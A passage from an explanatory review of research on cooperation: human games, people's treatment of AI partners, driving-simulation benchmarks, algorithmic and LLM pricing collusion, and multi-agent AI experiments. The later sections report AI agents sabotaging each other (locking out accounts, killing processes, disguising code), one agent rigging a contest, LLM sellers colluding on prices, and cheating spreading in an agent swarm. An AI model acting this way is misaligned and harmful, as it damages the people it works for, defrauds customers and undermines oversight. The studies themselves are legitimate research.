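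The calculation was worse at predicting who would try to cooperate in the first round. Boczoń and colleagues also changed the group size halfway through some sessions. People partly kept to their earlier behaviour at first, then moved towards the level of cooperation usual for the new size. Measuring cooperation just after such a change would therefore give a misleading figure.

Making success easier can also reduce cooperation. In a four-player version of the game, only two players had to cooperate for the group to succeed, yet people cooperated less than in pairs where both had to. Each of the four could hope to be one of the two who defected and earned more, and nothing in the game determined which two that should be. The same problem arises when only some of the drivers who could make room for an ambulance need to do so.

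Conversation had the largest effect. In a version where almost nobody cooperated without it, a chat before the game raised cooperation to 95 per cent at the start and 80 per cent over time. (The rate without chat was under 1 per cent, in the first round according to the published paper and in later rounds according to an earlier draft, *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Vespa, Weidman and Wilson, 2021).) The effect disappeared when the experimenters changed the chance of another round so that cooperation was only barely an equilibrium. Conversation can therefore settle what people expect of each other, but it doesn't remove a strong reason to defect.

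When the players are firms in a market, cooperation may mean keeping prices high at customers' expense. Boczoń and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such collusion became less likely as the number of firms grew, often as soon as there were more than two.

### When nobody knows the size of the group

People in these experiments knew how many others were in their group, but a pedestrian or a trader often doesn't. Judging by the calculation for the minimum-effort game, not knowing could make coordination slightly easier. If each person again chooses 7 with probability 0.95, and the number of others is uncertain but averages 14, the chance that everyone chooses 7 depends on how that number is distributed. If it follows a Poisson distribution, as in the games described earlier, the chance is about 50 per cent instead of 49. If there is either one other person or 27, with equal chances,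 it rises to 60 per cent, high enough to make 7 the better choice.

But this average combines near-certain success in a pair with failure three times out of four in the large group. It also assumes that people are just as willing to choose 7 when they don't know how many others there are. Not knowing may make them more cautious. Finding out would require an experiment that compares people who know the size of their group with people who know only the odds of each size.

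### Taking advantage of a machine

Replacing a human partner with a machine can change how people play even when the payoffs stay the same. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, give the example of two cars that meet where a broken-down truck has narrowed the road. If both slow down, they can pass each other. A driver who expects the other car to slow down can save time by pushing through, but if both drivers push through, both have to stop.

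One study compared 600 people in Japan with 604 in the United States. The American data came from an earlier study. Each person played one round of a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game, with either a human or an AI partner. In the trust game, the first player can end the game at once, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing.

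In the trust game, the first player should trust the second if the chance of getting 70 is above 43 per cent. A first player who doesn't trust a machine may expect it to be selfish, but that can't explain a second player's selfishness, because the partner has already taken the risk. The game can therefore separate fear of a machine from willingness to exploit it.

The Americans cooperated significantly less with AI partners than with people. The earlier study had found that they expected both to be equally cooperative, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. They also felt bad about exploiting a person but not a machine. In Japan, people cooperated equally with both and felt much the same about exploiting either. Before the experiment, Karpus and colleagues predicted that the Japanese would exploit machines too, though perhaps less than the Americans.

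Each role and condition had only about 100 people, so a comparison between two such groups can be off by up to 14 percentage points. The Japanese result makes a large difference unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. Previous studies had found little difference between the two countries in how people cooperate with each other. A carmaker therefore couldn't predict how people in a new country would treat its cars from how they treat other people alone.

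### Partners who can talk and retaliate

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) studied what happens when a machine can respond to bad treatment, which it cannot do in a single-round game. In their laboratory, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI. The payoffs were the same as in the example above, as was the 80 per cent chance of another round, so each of the seven games lasted five rounds on average.

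| Partner and condition | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, chat before every round | 85% |

People cooperated about 8 percentage points less with a human partner than with the AI when they could chat before every round. This difference was only marginally significant and was no longer distinguishable from zero in the last three games.

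The figure of 49 per cent is surprisingly low, because in every condition the AI cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten, and it rarely defected first. With these payoffs, people had a reason to try cooperating even if they thought the AI was only 27 per cent likely to cooperate. It seems that many didn't expect a silent machine to cooperate, or didn't think about later rounds, and that a short conversation was enough to change this. Talking again before every round added almost nothing, probably because there were few broken agreements to repair.

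People also followed different policies with the two kinds of partner. With chat before every round, an estimated 40 per cent of those with a human partner copied whatever the partner had done in the previous round, compared with zero per cent of those with an AI partner. The most common policy with the AI was to cooperate unconditionally, which 40 per cent of people did, compared with 15 per cent of those with a human partner. These percentages are rough because, when hardly anyone defects, a person who would always cooperate looks the same as one who would retaliate. Promises were a much better guide than threats to what people would do next, since people nearly always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time.

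This seems to contradict the American results that Karpus and colleagues report. Anwar and Georgalos cite several other studies, three of them from 2025, in which people also cooperated less once they knew that their partner was an AI. They also cite a 2019 study by Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, which found that disclosing the use of an algorithm can reduce efficiency. If people cooperate less with partners they know are bots, a company gains by hiding that it is using one.

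The difference between one meeting and many probably explains much of the conflict. The AI in the repeated game punished defection, and for longer than people did, so players lost more than they gained by exploiting it. In a single round, there is no later round in which to punish exploitation. Conversation also matters. Anwar and Georgalos mention work from 2018 in which even messages written in advance roughly doubled mutual cooperation between people and machines. Their own comparison with human partners included only pairs who could chat before every round, so it can't show whether people treat a silent machine worse than a silent person.

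Their comparison also can't separate the effect of the AI's label from that of its behaviour, because the AI was both labelled as a machine and more predictable than a human partner. *When Trust Collides* (2025) separates the two by giving the same kind of partner different labels. Thirty people each played 50 rounds against each of three opponents, described as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. All three were language-model agents. Any consistent difference between them must therefore come from the label or from how people's reactions to it changed the game, though 30 people are too few to measure a small effect precisely.

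### From the laboratory to streets and markets

Most people on a city street will never meet again, so experiments with changing partners are a better guide to their behaviour than experiments with fixed partners. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent when their partners changed. Most of the language models tested on the same task showed no such drop, and one cooperated in every round in both conditions. Using these models in place of people would have hidden one of the largest effects in the experiment. Firms that meet in the same market every day are closer to fixed partners, so experiments with few players and repeated games apply better to them.

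The small stakes in these experiments limit how well the results apply to pedestrians. A student in the minimum-effort experiment could earn between $5.74 and $35.30 in a typical two-hour session. Multiplying every payment by a thousand would probably reduce careless mistakes, as quantal response models predict, but it would leave the threshold at one half, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of gains to losses. That ratio is very different on a street, as the crossing game showed, and fear of injury should make pedestrians more cautious than the laboratory results suggest.

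One concern about the games with machines is that exploiting a machine in the laboratory does so little harm. An American who betrayed an AI partner in the trust game gained about 60 cents more, and no identifiable person was hurt. An automated car may have passengers, and someone who feels nothing about cheating a program may still hesitate to make a car with a child inside brake hard. But the pedestrians Soni and Fox studied deliberately tested a real vehicle with an operator on board, so the presence of a person doesn't always deter people.

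Ten rounds are also few compared with a year of daily journeys. Long experience could reduce cooperation, as it did among the students in large groups, or increase it, as it did in fixed pairs. Laboratory results are more useful here for identifying what raises or lowers cooperation than for predicting how much people in a city will eventually cooperate.

Student samples seem to be a bigger problem for the experiments with machines than for those on group size. Large groups had more trouble coordinating than small ones among both American undergraduates in 1990 and Austrian schoolchildren in 2009, and the calculation is a reason to expect the same elsewhere. But how people treat machines differs even between two rich countries that both adopted the technology early. It may also change quickly, and Karpus and colleagues collected their Japanese data in the summer of 2021, more than a year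 before the release of ChatGPT gave millions of people their first conversation with a language model.

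## What simulated populations show

Researchers use *agent-based simulation* to study larger groups or longer periods than a laboratory allows. They write a rule for each actor, let the actors respond to each other step by step, and repeat the simulation many times with different random choices. This gives a distribution of outcomes instead of a single forecast.

Suppose ten people wait at a kerb for ten seconds. Each second, each person still waiting has a 1 per cent chance of stepping out if nobody has gone yet, and a 30 per cent chance once somebody has. In about 37 per cent of runs nobody crosses, and in a little over 40 per cent at least eight people do. On average about five people cross, but exactly five cross in only about 3 per cent of runs, so a forecast of five would nearly always be wrong.

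With 10,000 runs, the 37 per cent figure is accurate to within about one point. But the runs provide no evidence for the 30 per cent chance of following, which is invented. If people didn't follow each other at all, the average would be about one instead of five, and no one could tell from the output which version is closer to a real street.

### Road users that react

The simplest way to test a driving program is to replay recorded traffic around it, but the recorded drivers can't respond when the car does something new. Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) note in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* that replay makes other drivers look far too aggressive, because they never leave their recorded paths. Simulated drivers that follow simple rules yield too readily. Developers therefore train models on recordings to produce road users that react.

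The challenge is a public competition run by Waymo, a driverless taxi company, to measure how realistic such models are. Entrants get about one second of recorded traffic and simulate the next eight seconds 32 times, for up to 128 road users. A simulation is realistic if its outcomes have the same distribution as real traffic. Each real situation happened only once, so the score measures how probable the real outcome was, based on the 32 simulations. If a simulated cyclist hits something in 8 of the 32 runs and the real cyclist didn't, the collision part of the score is about 24/32, or 0.75.

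The original score was a weighted average of nine such measures, covering movement, interaction with others and position on the road. Waymo's competition page, *Sim Agents*, lists a tenth, added in 2025, for running red lights. The score rewards variety, so one model scored 11 per cent higher when it produced 32 different futures than when it repeated its best guess 32 times. Even an exact copy of the recording can't score 1, because most of the measures pool all eight seconds, which spreads the probability over every speed the driver had in that time. In 2023 such a copy scored 0.722, the best entry scored 0.645, and a model in which everyone kept a constant speed and direction scored 0.287.

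*AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) gives more recent results for nine systems, which score between 0.773 and 0.787. The top six are within 0.002 of each other. Waymo has changed how it calculates scores since 2023, so these aren't comparable with the earlier ones. SUMO, an older simulator with hand-written rules, gets 0.653 on the 2024 edition, according to *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025).

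A high score does not always indicate good driving. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse took recorded human driving and removed every collision and road departure. The result scored only 0.72, which would have ranked 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard. Collisions and road departures make up half the score, and the recordings contain many that probably never happened. In a sample of 5,000 situations, 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths included a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road. Cornelisse attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors.

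Some penalty for perfect driving is reasonable in a simulation of other people, since real drivers get distracted. But a model shouldn't gain points for reproducing faulty labels, and differences of 0.001 at the top of the table may come almost entirely from how closely models reproduce those errors.

The competition also has entrants simulate the car together with the traffic around it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReactSim-Bench* that this makes the task too easy, because the model's predictions about the car always come true. They built 2,636 situations in which the car leaves its recorded path, for example by changing lane or stopping. The table shows the average number of surrounding vehicles that caused a collision with the car in each situation.

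| Simulator | Model also controls the car | Car leaves its recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| MTR | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| VBD | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| CTG | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| Replay of the recording | – | 0.983 |

All four models react to some extent, since they do better than replay. But SMART, which won the competition in 2024, causes about eleven times as many collisions when it doesn't control the car, and its large advantage over MTR almost disappears. Zhang and colleagues chose situations that force other road users to react, and the car kept to a fixed path whatever they did, so these figures are not crash rates for ordinary traffic. In a different test, where the car planned its own route, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues report a collision rate with the car of 10 to 13 per cent for their model, compared with 35 to 38 per cent for an earlier one.

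### Imitation and self-play

Developers can also train simulated drivers without recordings. In *self-play*, many copies of a program share simulated roads and learn by trial and error. They might, for example, gain points for reaching a destination and lose them for crashing. Gigaflow, a self-play system, reportedly drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce Gigaflow's results with different software, but the attempt didn't match its performance.

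Self-play drivers tend to be safer than imitators but less like people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), pure self-play scored 0.68 on Waymo's realism measure, and self-play with a little human data scored 0.725. A version of SMART that imitated 52 days of human driving scored 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer journeys. *TerraTransfer* (2026) found that speed and acceleration were the least humanlike aspects of a safe self-play driver. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) found that choosing better training situations improved performance, but concluded that realism won't improve unless the rewards change.

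Hybrids of self-play and imitation look like the best compromise so far. *SPACeR* (2025) rewards self-play drivers for staying close to an imitation model. These drivers had fewer collisions and left the road less often than pure imitators, and their models ran about ten times as fast. But as *TerraZero* (2026) points out, such methods still depend on a model trained on recorded driving, so they inherit some of the gaps in the recordings.

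Simulated drivers that imitate recorded human driving are better for testing how a car handles ordinary traffic. Drivers trained through self-play are more useful for situations that recordings rarely contain, although they may respond in ways that no person would.

### When two conventions meet

Drivers who learn only from copies of themselves can also settle on a convention, such as pulling over to the left, that works perfectly among the copies but fails with anyone else. In the experiment by Hammond and colleagues mentioned earlier, two language models with different conventions blocked an ambulance in 31 of 40 simulations.

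In a simulation, an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. One AI model described the scene in writing, and two others each used the description to choose a simple action, such as moving to the right lane or keeping its speed. Those two had learned either American or Indian driving rules from questions and answers that another model wrote and people then reviewed. A run failed if their actions conflicted and blocked the ambulance.

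Forty runs are enough to show a large effect, since even allowing for chance, the failure rate would be between about 63 and 88 per cent. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment leaves out complex sensors and continuous steering. Its main lesson is that a company that tested its cars only against copies of themselves would probably see no failures of this kind.

Two cars with a shared goal could solve the problem by communicating. One could announce its move and the other could adjust, since a false message would help neither. But cars from different makers need a common way to exchange messages, and some decisions leave no time to do so.

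### Programs that learn to set prices

In pricing, the worry is that programs will coordinate too well. The best-known simulation is by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. It is now mainly of historical interest as a model of software, because it used *Q-learning*, a simple method from the 1980s. Each firm's program keeps a table with a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every price *a* it could charge after every combination *s* of last round's prices. After each round, it updates one entry:

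$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

Here π is the profit just earned, *s*′ is the new combination of prices, α is the speed of learning, and δ is the weight on future profits, normally 0.95. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries a random one, less often over time. With two firms and 15 possible prices, the table has 15³ = 3,375 entries.

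The simulation measures collusion by the share of the possible extra profit that the firms obtain:

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^{N}}{\pi^{M} - \pi^{N}}$$

Δ measures the firms' average profit after their pricing programs have learned, on a scale where 0 is the profit at the equilibrium of a single round (full competition) and 1 is the profit if the firms set prices together like a monopoly (perfect collusion). In the main example, Δ averaged 0.85 with two firms, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to collude.

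High prices alone could mean that the programs had failed to learn. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other program cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to roughly the old price. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness, which is how human cartels deter their members from undercutting. Adding firms weakened collusion, as in laboratory markets with people, but some collusion remained even with four firms.

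The strongest objection is that the two programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle on stable strategies. That is more than 2,300 years at one price change a day, or about 590 days at one a minute, with heavy losses from random prices along the way. A firm could avoid this by training its program in a simulation first, but the program would then face rivals it hadn't trained with, much like the two drivers with different conventions. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) tested this and found that collusion consistently broke down when trained programs faced new opponents, unless the programs had fewer strategies to choose from.

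Prices also depend on details of the learning rule. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found that prices were much closer to competitive levels when programs also updated the values of prices they hadn't charged, by working out what those prices would have earned. Such updating seems realistic for a firm that understands its customers. *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (Abada and Lambin, 2023) suggests that programs may keep prices high because they explored too little, without any sophisticated strategy.

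In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji found two ways that trading programs can keep profits high without communicating. They simulated traders with private information who used Q-learning. When other trading in the market was fairly calm, the programs learned to trade less aggressively and to punish any trader who didn't. When other trading was noisy, a few unlucky results led the programs to abandon aggressive trading permanently. A regulator who looked only for signs of punishment would miss the second case.

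These simulations show that collusion without communication is possible, but not how common it is. Petrol prices in Germany provide evidence about real sellers. Language-model agents can reach high prices much faster than Q-learning agents because they don't start from an empty table.

### Language models as simulated people

Unlike Q-learning programs, which start with no information about how people behave, language models are trained on a vast amount of human writing. Researchers have therefore begun to use them in place of survey participants. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The model predicted each person's answers to a standard social survey 85 per cent as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

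Later tests are less encouraging. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) compared people with simulated versions of themselves on 164 outcomes from 19 studies. The correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged only about 0.2. Part of the difference from earlier results probably comes from the measure. If 80 per cent of people agree with a statement, a model that always predicts agreement is right 80 per cent of the time but can't identify who disagrees. Giving the model more detail about each person helped it predict who would score higher than whom, but did little to improve its predictions of exact answers or population averages.

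*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models predict the way a group's answers are distributed. On a scale where 100 is perfect, the best model scored about 41. Larger models did better, but extra computing time for each answer didn't help. Training models to follow instructions improved predictions where most people agree and worsened them where opinions differ. This loss of accuracy is a serious flaw for a safety engineer, because the unusual reactions occur where people disagree.

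Simulated people also vary too little, as the study of digital twins found. This matters much more for rare behaviour than for averages. Suppose boldness follows a bell curve, and only people at least two standard deviations above the average, about 230 in 10,000, step out in front of moving cars. If the simulated population has the right average but half the spread, the same level of boldness is four standard deviations above the average, and a simulation of 10,000 people will usually contain nobody who steps out.

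Language models can fail in games as well as in surveys. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which each player asks for between 11 and 20 units of money and receives a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. People's choices spread over several levels of reasoning, as in the level-*k* models described earlier. Nearly every method of prompting or training the language models failed to reproduce that spread. In the prisoner's dilemma study described earlier, most models also failed to react when their partners changed.

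Language models seem useful for trying out survey wording or guessing the direction of an effect. They are much less reliable for estimating how many people will do something unusual.

### Behaviour that nobody put in

A simulation can contain only behaviour that its builder wrote or its data included. In Waymo's competition, for example, every road user is a box with a position and a direction, so nobody can hold up a false stop sign. No road user can appear after the simulation starts, which rules out a child running out from behind a parked van. Montali and colleagues left out such late appearances to keep the first version simple, but they say driving software needs to be ready for them.

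Data can also record what people did without recording why. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues give the example of a driver who slows down near a blind corner. If the data contain only the positions of other vehicles, they show the braking but not the wall that caused it. In scenes where many road users were hidden from view, a model trained on positions alone had a collision rate of 58 per cent. Their model, which also predicts the shape of the surroundings from laser scans, reduced this to 15 per cent.

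Rare behaviour is hard to learn even when the data record it well. The competition's training set has 486,995 short scenes, so a reaction that occurs in one in 100,000 scenes would appear about five times. Some methods also discard simulated futures that contain collisions. This makes the traffic look sensible, but it can hide crashes that the car under test would have caused.

Developers can search for rare events instead of waiting for them. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues steered one simulated vehicle towards another and produced the intended collision in 42 per cent of trials, at widely varying speeds and angles. This is a good way to find dangerous combinations of familiar moves, but it doesn't add new ones. Developers also direct the attacking vehicle only towards a goal they have chosen, which in this case was a crash.

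Another remedy is to add different types of driver by hand. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tests driving software among aggressive and cautious drivers. The aggressive drivers tended to go faster and overtake more, but in some scenes drivers of both types failed to behave as intended. Labeling drivers "aggressive" therefore doesn't ensure that a test covers aggressive driving.

None of these methods would likely have produced the pedestrians in Soni and Fox's experiment who stepped in front of the vehicle to test its safety operator. Recordings of ordinary traffic contain no such operator, and a programmer would have had to think of this behavior first. Developers can add it to the simulation once they have seen it, but by then people may be doing something else.

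## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Experimenters can also put AI agents into a group and record what the agents do. Experimenters can then restart the group from any moment and change one thing, which is impossible with people.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports the widest set of such experiments. Anthropic tested only its own Claude language models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 were the oldest models in its comparisons, and Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were newer.

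### Tasks on which newer models did better

In one experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual computer, and all shared a forum and a store of code. To change the game, an agent opened a *pull request*, a proposed change that takes effect only once someone merges it into the main version. The share of requests that were merged fell as groups grew, most steeply for the two oldest models. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but completed few of them. The proposed changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Conflicts can increase much faster than the number of agents, because 10 agents form 45 pairs and 80 agents form 3,160.

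Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of their requests, but mainly by avoiding each other's work. Anthropic measured how much of each agent's files other agents had written, and the amount was typically very low for these two models. Only Sonnet 5 agents both merged most of their requests and shared files. Judging the groups by merged requests alone would therefore have made Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview look more cooperative than they were.

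Telling the agents which teams to form, or putting one of them in charge as "CEO", made little difference. Whichever model built them, the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and steep learning curves, even when the agents coordinated better.

Some tasks need little coordination. Anthropic gave 45 agents a forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. A group of Mythos Preview agents found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (pieces of words), or about 10 per million. Independent agents, each assigned one part of the code, found 21 flaws in 6.5 million tokens, or about 3 per million. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code that no independent agent was assigned to search. In the code that both searched, the two methods performed about equally well per token. Much of the group's advantage therefore seems to come from freedom to choose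 where to look, not from communication. The choice of model mattered more. A group of Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws.

The clearest improvement was in handling incompatible goals. Three copies of one model had to rewrite the same program on the same machine, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran this test 120 times per model, for four hours each time. With every model, the agents were only pursuing their own goals, but they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's accounts, repeatedly stopped each other's programs and disguised their own code as someone else's.

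In most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or time ran out before the run was resolved. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably above 94 per cent.

A truce wasn't always a good result. Mythos agents often locked the others out first and restored their access later, by which time a real business might have lost hours of work. In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents held a contest to see which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The people who had asked for the other two languages had no say in the contest. The agents did better when they explained the conflict and asked a human to decide, which happened in many of the runs that ended in a truce.

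Newer models were also better at dealing with a dishonest informant. In each run, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted informants. One lied at a fixed rate, and the agent was not warned. If two informants disagree about a road, the listener can't tell which is lying, but a third report can settle it. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. A real attacker would be harder to catch, because they could tell the truth for weeks and lie only when the stakes were high.

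A related experiment tested whether groups listen to a member who knows something important. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, but facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. A single agent given all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents reached a majority for the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 runs, but groups of the other models did so in only 17 to 36 per cent. Four agents choosing by coin flip would reach such a majority 31 per cent of the time.

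Making agents more suspicious would probably help against the liar but hurt in the second task, where the group has to trust one member against the apparent consensus. Human institutions deal with this tradeoff partly through reputation, which agents lack if they meet only once and don't remember each other.

### Copies of one model make similar choices

In an early version of the game experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch (a separate working copy of the code) the same name, although they could have typed almost anything. Two agents picked at random from the 30 would therefore have matched at least 35 per cent of the time. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs gave their first story the same title. In a group instructed to make something impressive, over half of the agents chose one of two kinds of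 program and then ran into similar problems, even though they could have warned each other.

This behaviour is correlated, so by the averaging formula given earlier, adding more copies does little to cancel it out. It is harmless when agents are naming things, but it can do harm when they share something scarce. In another experiment, agents managed jobs for a system that could process only a limited number. They soon set up programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. Asking more often makes sense for one agent if the others don't, but all of them did it. Similarly, agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma could talk to each other, but they still settled on the same strategy and then all defected at the same time.

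The agents in these experiments ran on the same model with much the same instructions, and often started at the same time. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and come from different developers. The 18 out of 30 figure is therefore probably nearer the top of the range than the middle. But thousands of businesses may buy the same assistant from the same supplier, and those copies would start out very similar. Anthropic doesn't compare older and newer models on this point, so there is no evidence that the problem is going away.

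A shared forum where agents agree on rules might help, but Anthropic notes that this depends on the agents' instructions and on how readily the model cooperates. Making each agent wait a random time before asking again would be simpler, and computers that share a network connection have long done this.

### Sellers that keep prices high

Similar choices can also weaken competition. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods that they bought at the same wholesale price, and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without private messages, they used the public list to match each other's prices to the penny. Banning private messages was therefore not enough to prevent collusion. Anthropic doesn't give the number of runs or how far prices rose above the competitive level, so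 the experiment shows that eight sellers can collude but not how much buyers lose.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) measured the effect more precisely for two sellers. They used the same simulated market as Calvano and colleagues, but replaced the Q-learning programs with OpenAI's GPT-4. In each of 300 rounds, both agents saw the past prices and their own sales, wrote notes for the next round and set a price. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit. They could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them that their rival was a program.

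Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. One version repeated that profit was the goal, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to those of a monopoly. When asked whether a lower price than their rival's would sell more, the agents with the first version answered yes 20 times out of 20, so they already had the information in the second. A change of emphasis was enough to change prices, and a shopkeeper writing such instructions would have no reason to expect this.

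To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues restarted the runs from earlier points and replaced one agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than the agents' own explanations, which may not reflect what determines their choices. In theory, sellers who care less about the future should find it harder to collude, because the threat of later punishment matters less to them. But when the prompt about lower prices also included an instruction to prefer earlier profits, the average price stayed at 1.69.

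In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer GPT-5.2, using the instructions that had led to the highest prices. The average price over 21 runs was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopoly. The agents earned about 43 per cent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. Two Q-learning programs earned about twice that share but needed far longer to learn. Judging by profits, GPT-5.2 colluded less than GPT-4 had, but using a better model did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

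The information the agents receive seems to matter as much as the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheaper of two sellers gets every customer. Most ordinary learning programs end up charging close to cost in such a market. Language-model agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and set a new price every round kept prices high. But prices fell almost to cost when the agents saw only summaries of their own results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds.

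Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time in a market like the one Fish and colleagues used. Hiding the rival's price and summarising the history reduced prices the most. It made little difference whether an agent named a single price or gave probabilities for several. Each version had only five runs, and the results varied widely, so the effect sizes are rough estimates. Hiding prices would be hard in practice, because shops have to show them to customers and rivals can see them too.

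Firms may want to use language-model agents even where the agents lower prices. Against four ordinary learning programs, an agent that saw only summaries earned 71 to 72 per cent of the total profit over 2,000 rounds, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. But one learning program that used the other seller's prices stayed just below a language-model agent's price and took 71 per cent of the profit. Researchers who test only copies of one agent against each other would miss both results.

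### How errors and conventions spread

Agents also affect each other by passing on text. In the report on multi-agent risks discussed earlier, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, for example for teenagers or with humour. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each original article. GPT-3.5 could answer about 96 per cent of them from the originals, but under 60 per cent from the eighth rewrite.

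Each rewriting loses about 6 per cent of the remaining correct answers, a loss small enough that an editor who compares only neighbouring versions could miss it. Part of the loss may be harmless, because a humorous version for teenagers will leave some facts out. GPT-3.5 is also long outdated, and current models probably preserve more. But even small losses build up. If each rewriting preserved 99 per cent of the facts, 92 per cent would survive eight rewritings and only 37 per cent a hundred.

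Groups of agents can also develop conventions that nobody gave them. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) used the *naming game*, in which two agents at a time try to choose the same name for something. Each agent uses its memory of earlier rounds to guess what its next partner will choose. In the simplest form of the game, two players who match forget every other name they know, so a name that succeeds a few times tends to spread until everyone uses it.

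In the experiment, some names won more often than others even when individual agents had no initial preference. This can happen if agents react to failure differently depending on which name they used. Suppose they are equally likely to begin with either of two names, but slightly more likely to give up the second after a mismatch. Over many meetings, the first name will win more often, although testing one agent at a time on its first choice would show no bias.

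The experiment also showed that a *committed minority*, a few agents that always use a new name, could overturn an established convention once there were enough of them. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024) describes similar experiments in which experimenters added computer programs that always used a new name to ten groups of people. The programs made up between 15 and 35 per cent of a group, and the tipping point was about 25 per cent. Outside the laboratory, estimates of the tipping point range from 0.3 per cent for some changes in language to 40 per cent for gender conventions in company leadership, so the 25 per cent figure does not apply everywhere.

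A threshold of this kind does little to stop an attacker with many identities. If a group starts with 100 honest agents, the attacker needs to add only 34 copies of one agent to make up a quarter of it.

Critics argue that these results can't be told apart from data leakage, in which the models repeat patterns from their training text. They also call it trivial that agents agree on a name when the rules make them drop the alternatives. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that this rule is a standard part of the game and doesn't explain the uneven choice of names or the tipping points. That is a good answer to the second criticism. Leakage is harder to rule out, but it matters mostly to researchers who want to use such groups to learn about people. It makes little difference to predictions about deployed agents, because they were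 trained on the same text.

### Rule-breaking among 100 agents

Davide Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out to study how a large group of agents collaborates and ended up recording how cheating spreads (*A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, September 2026). They had 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, try to prove 71 mathematical conjectures, which ranged from simple exercises to unsolved problems.

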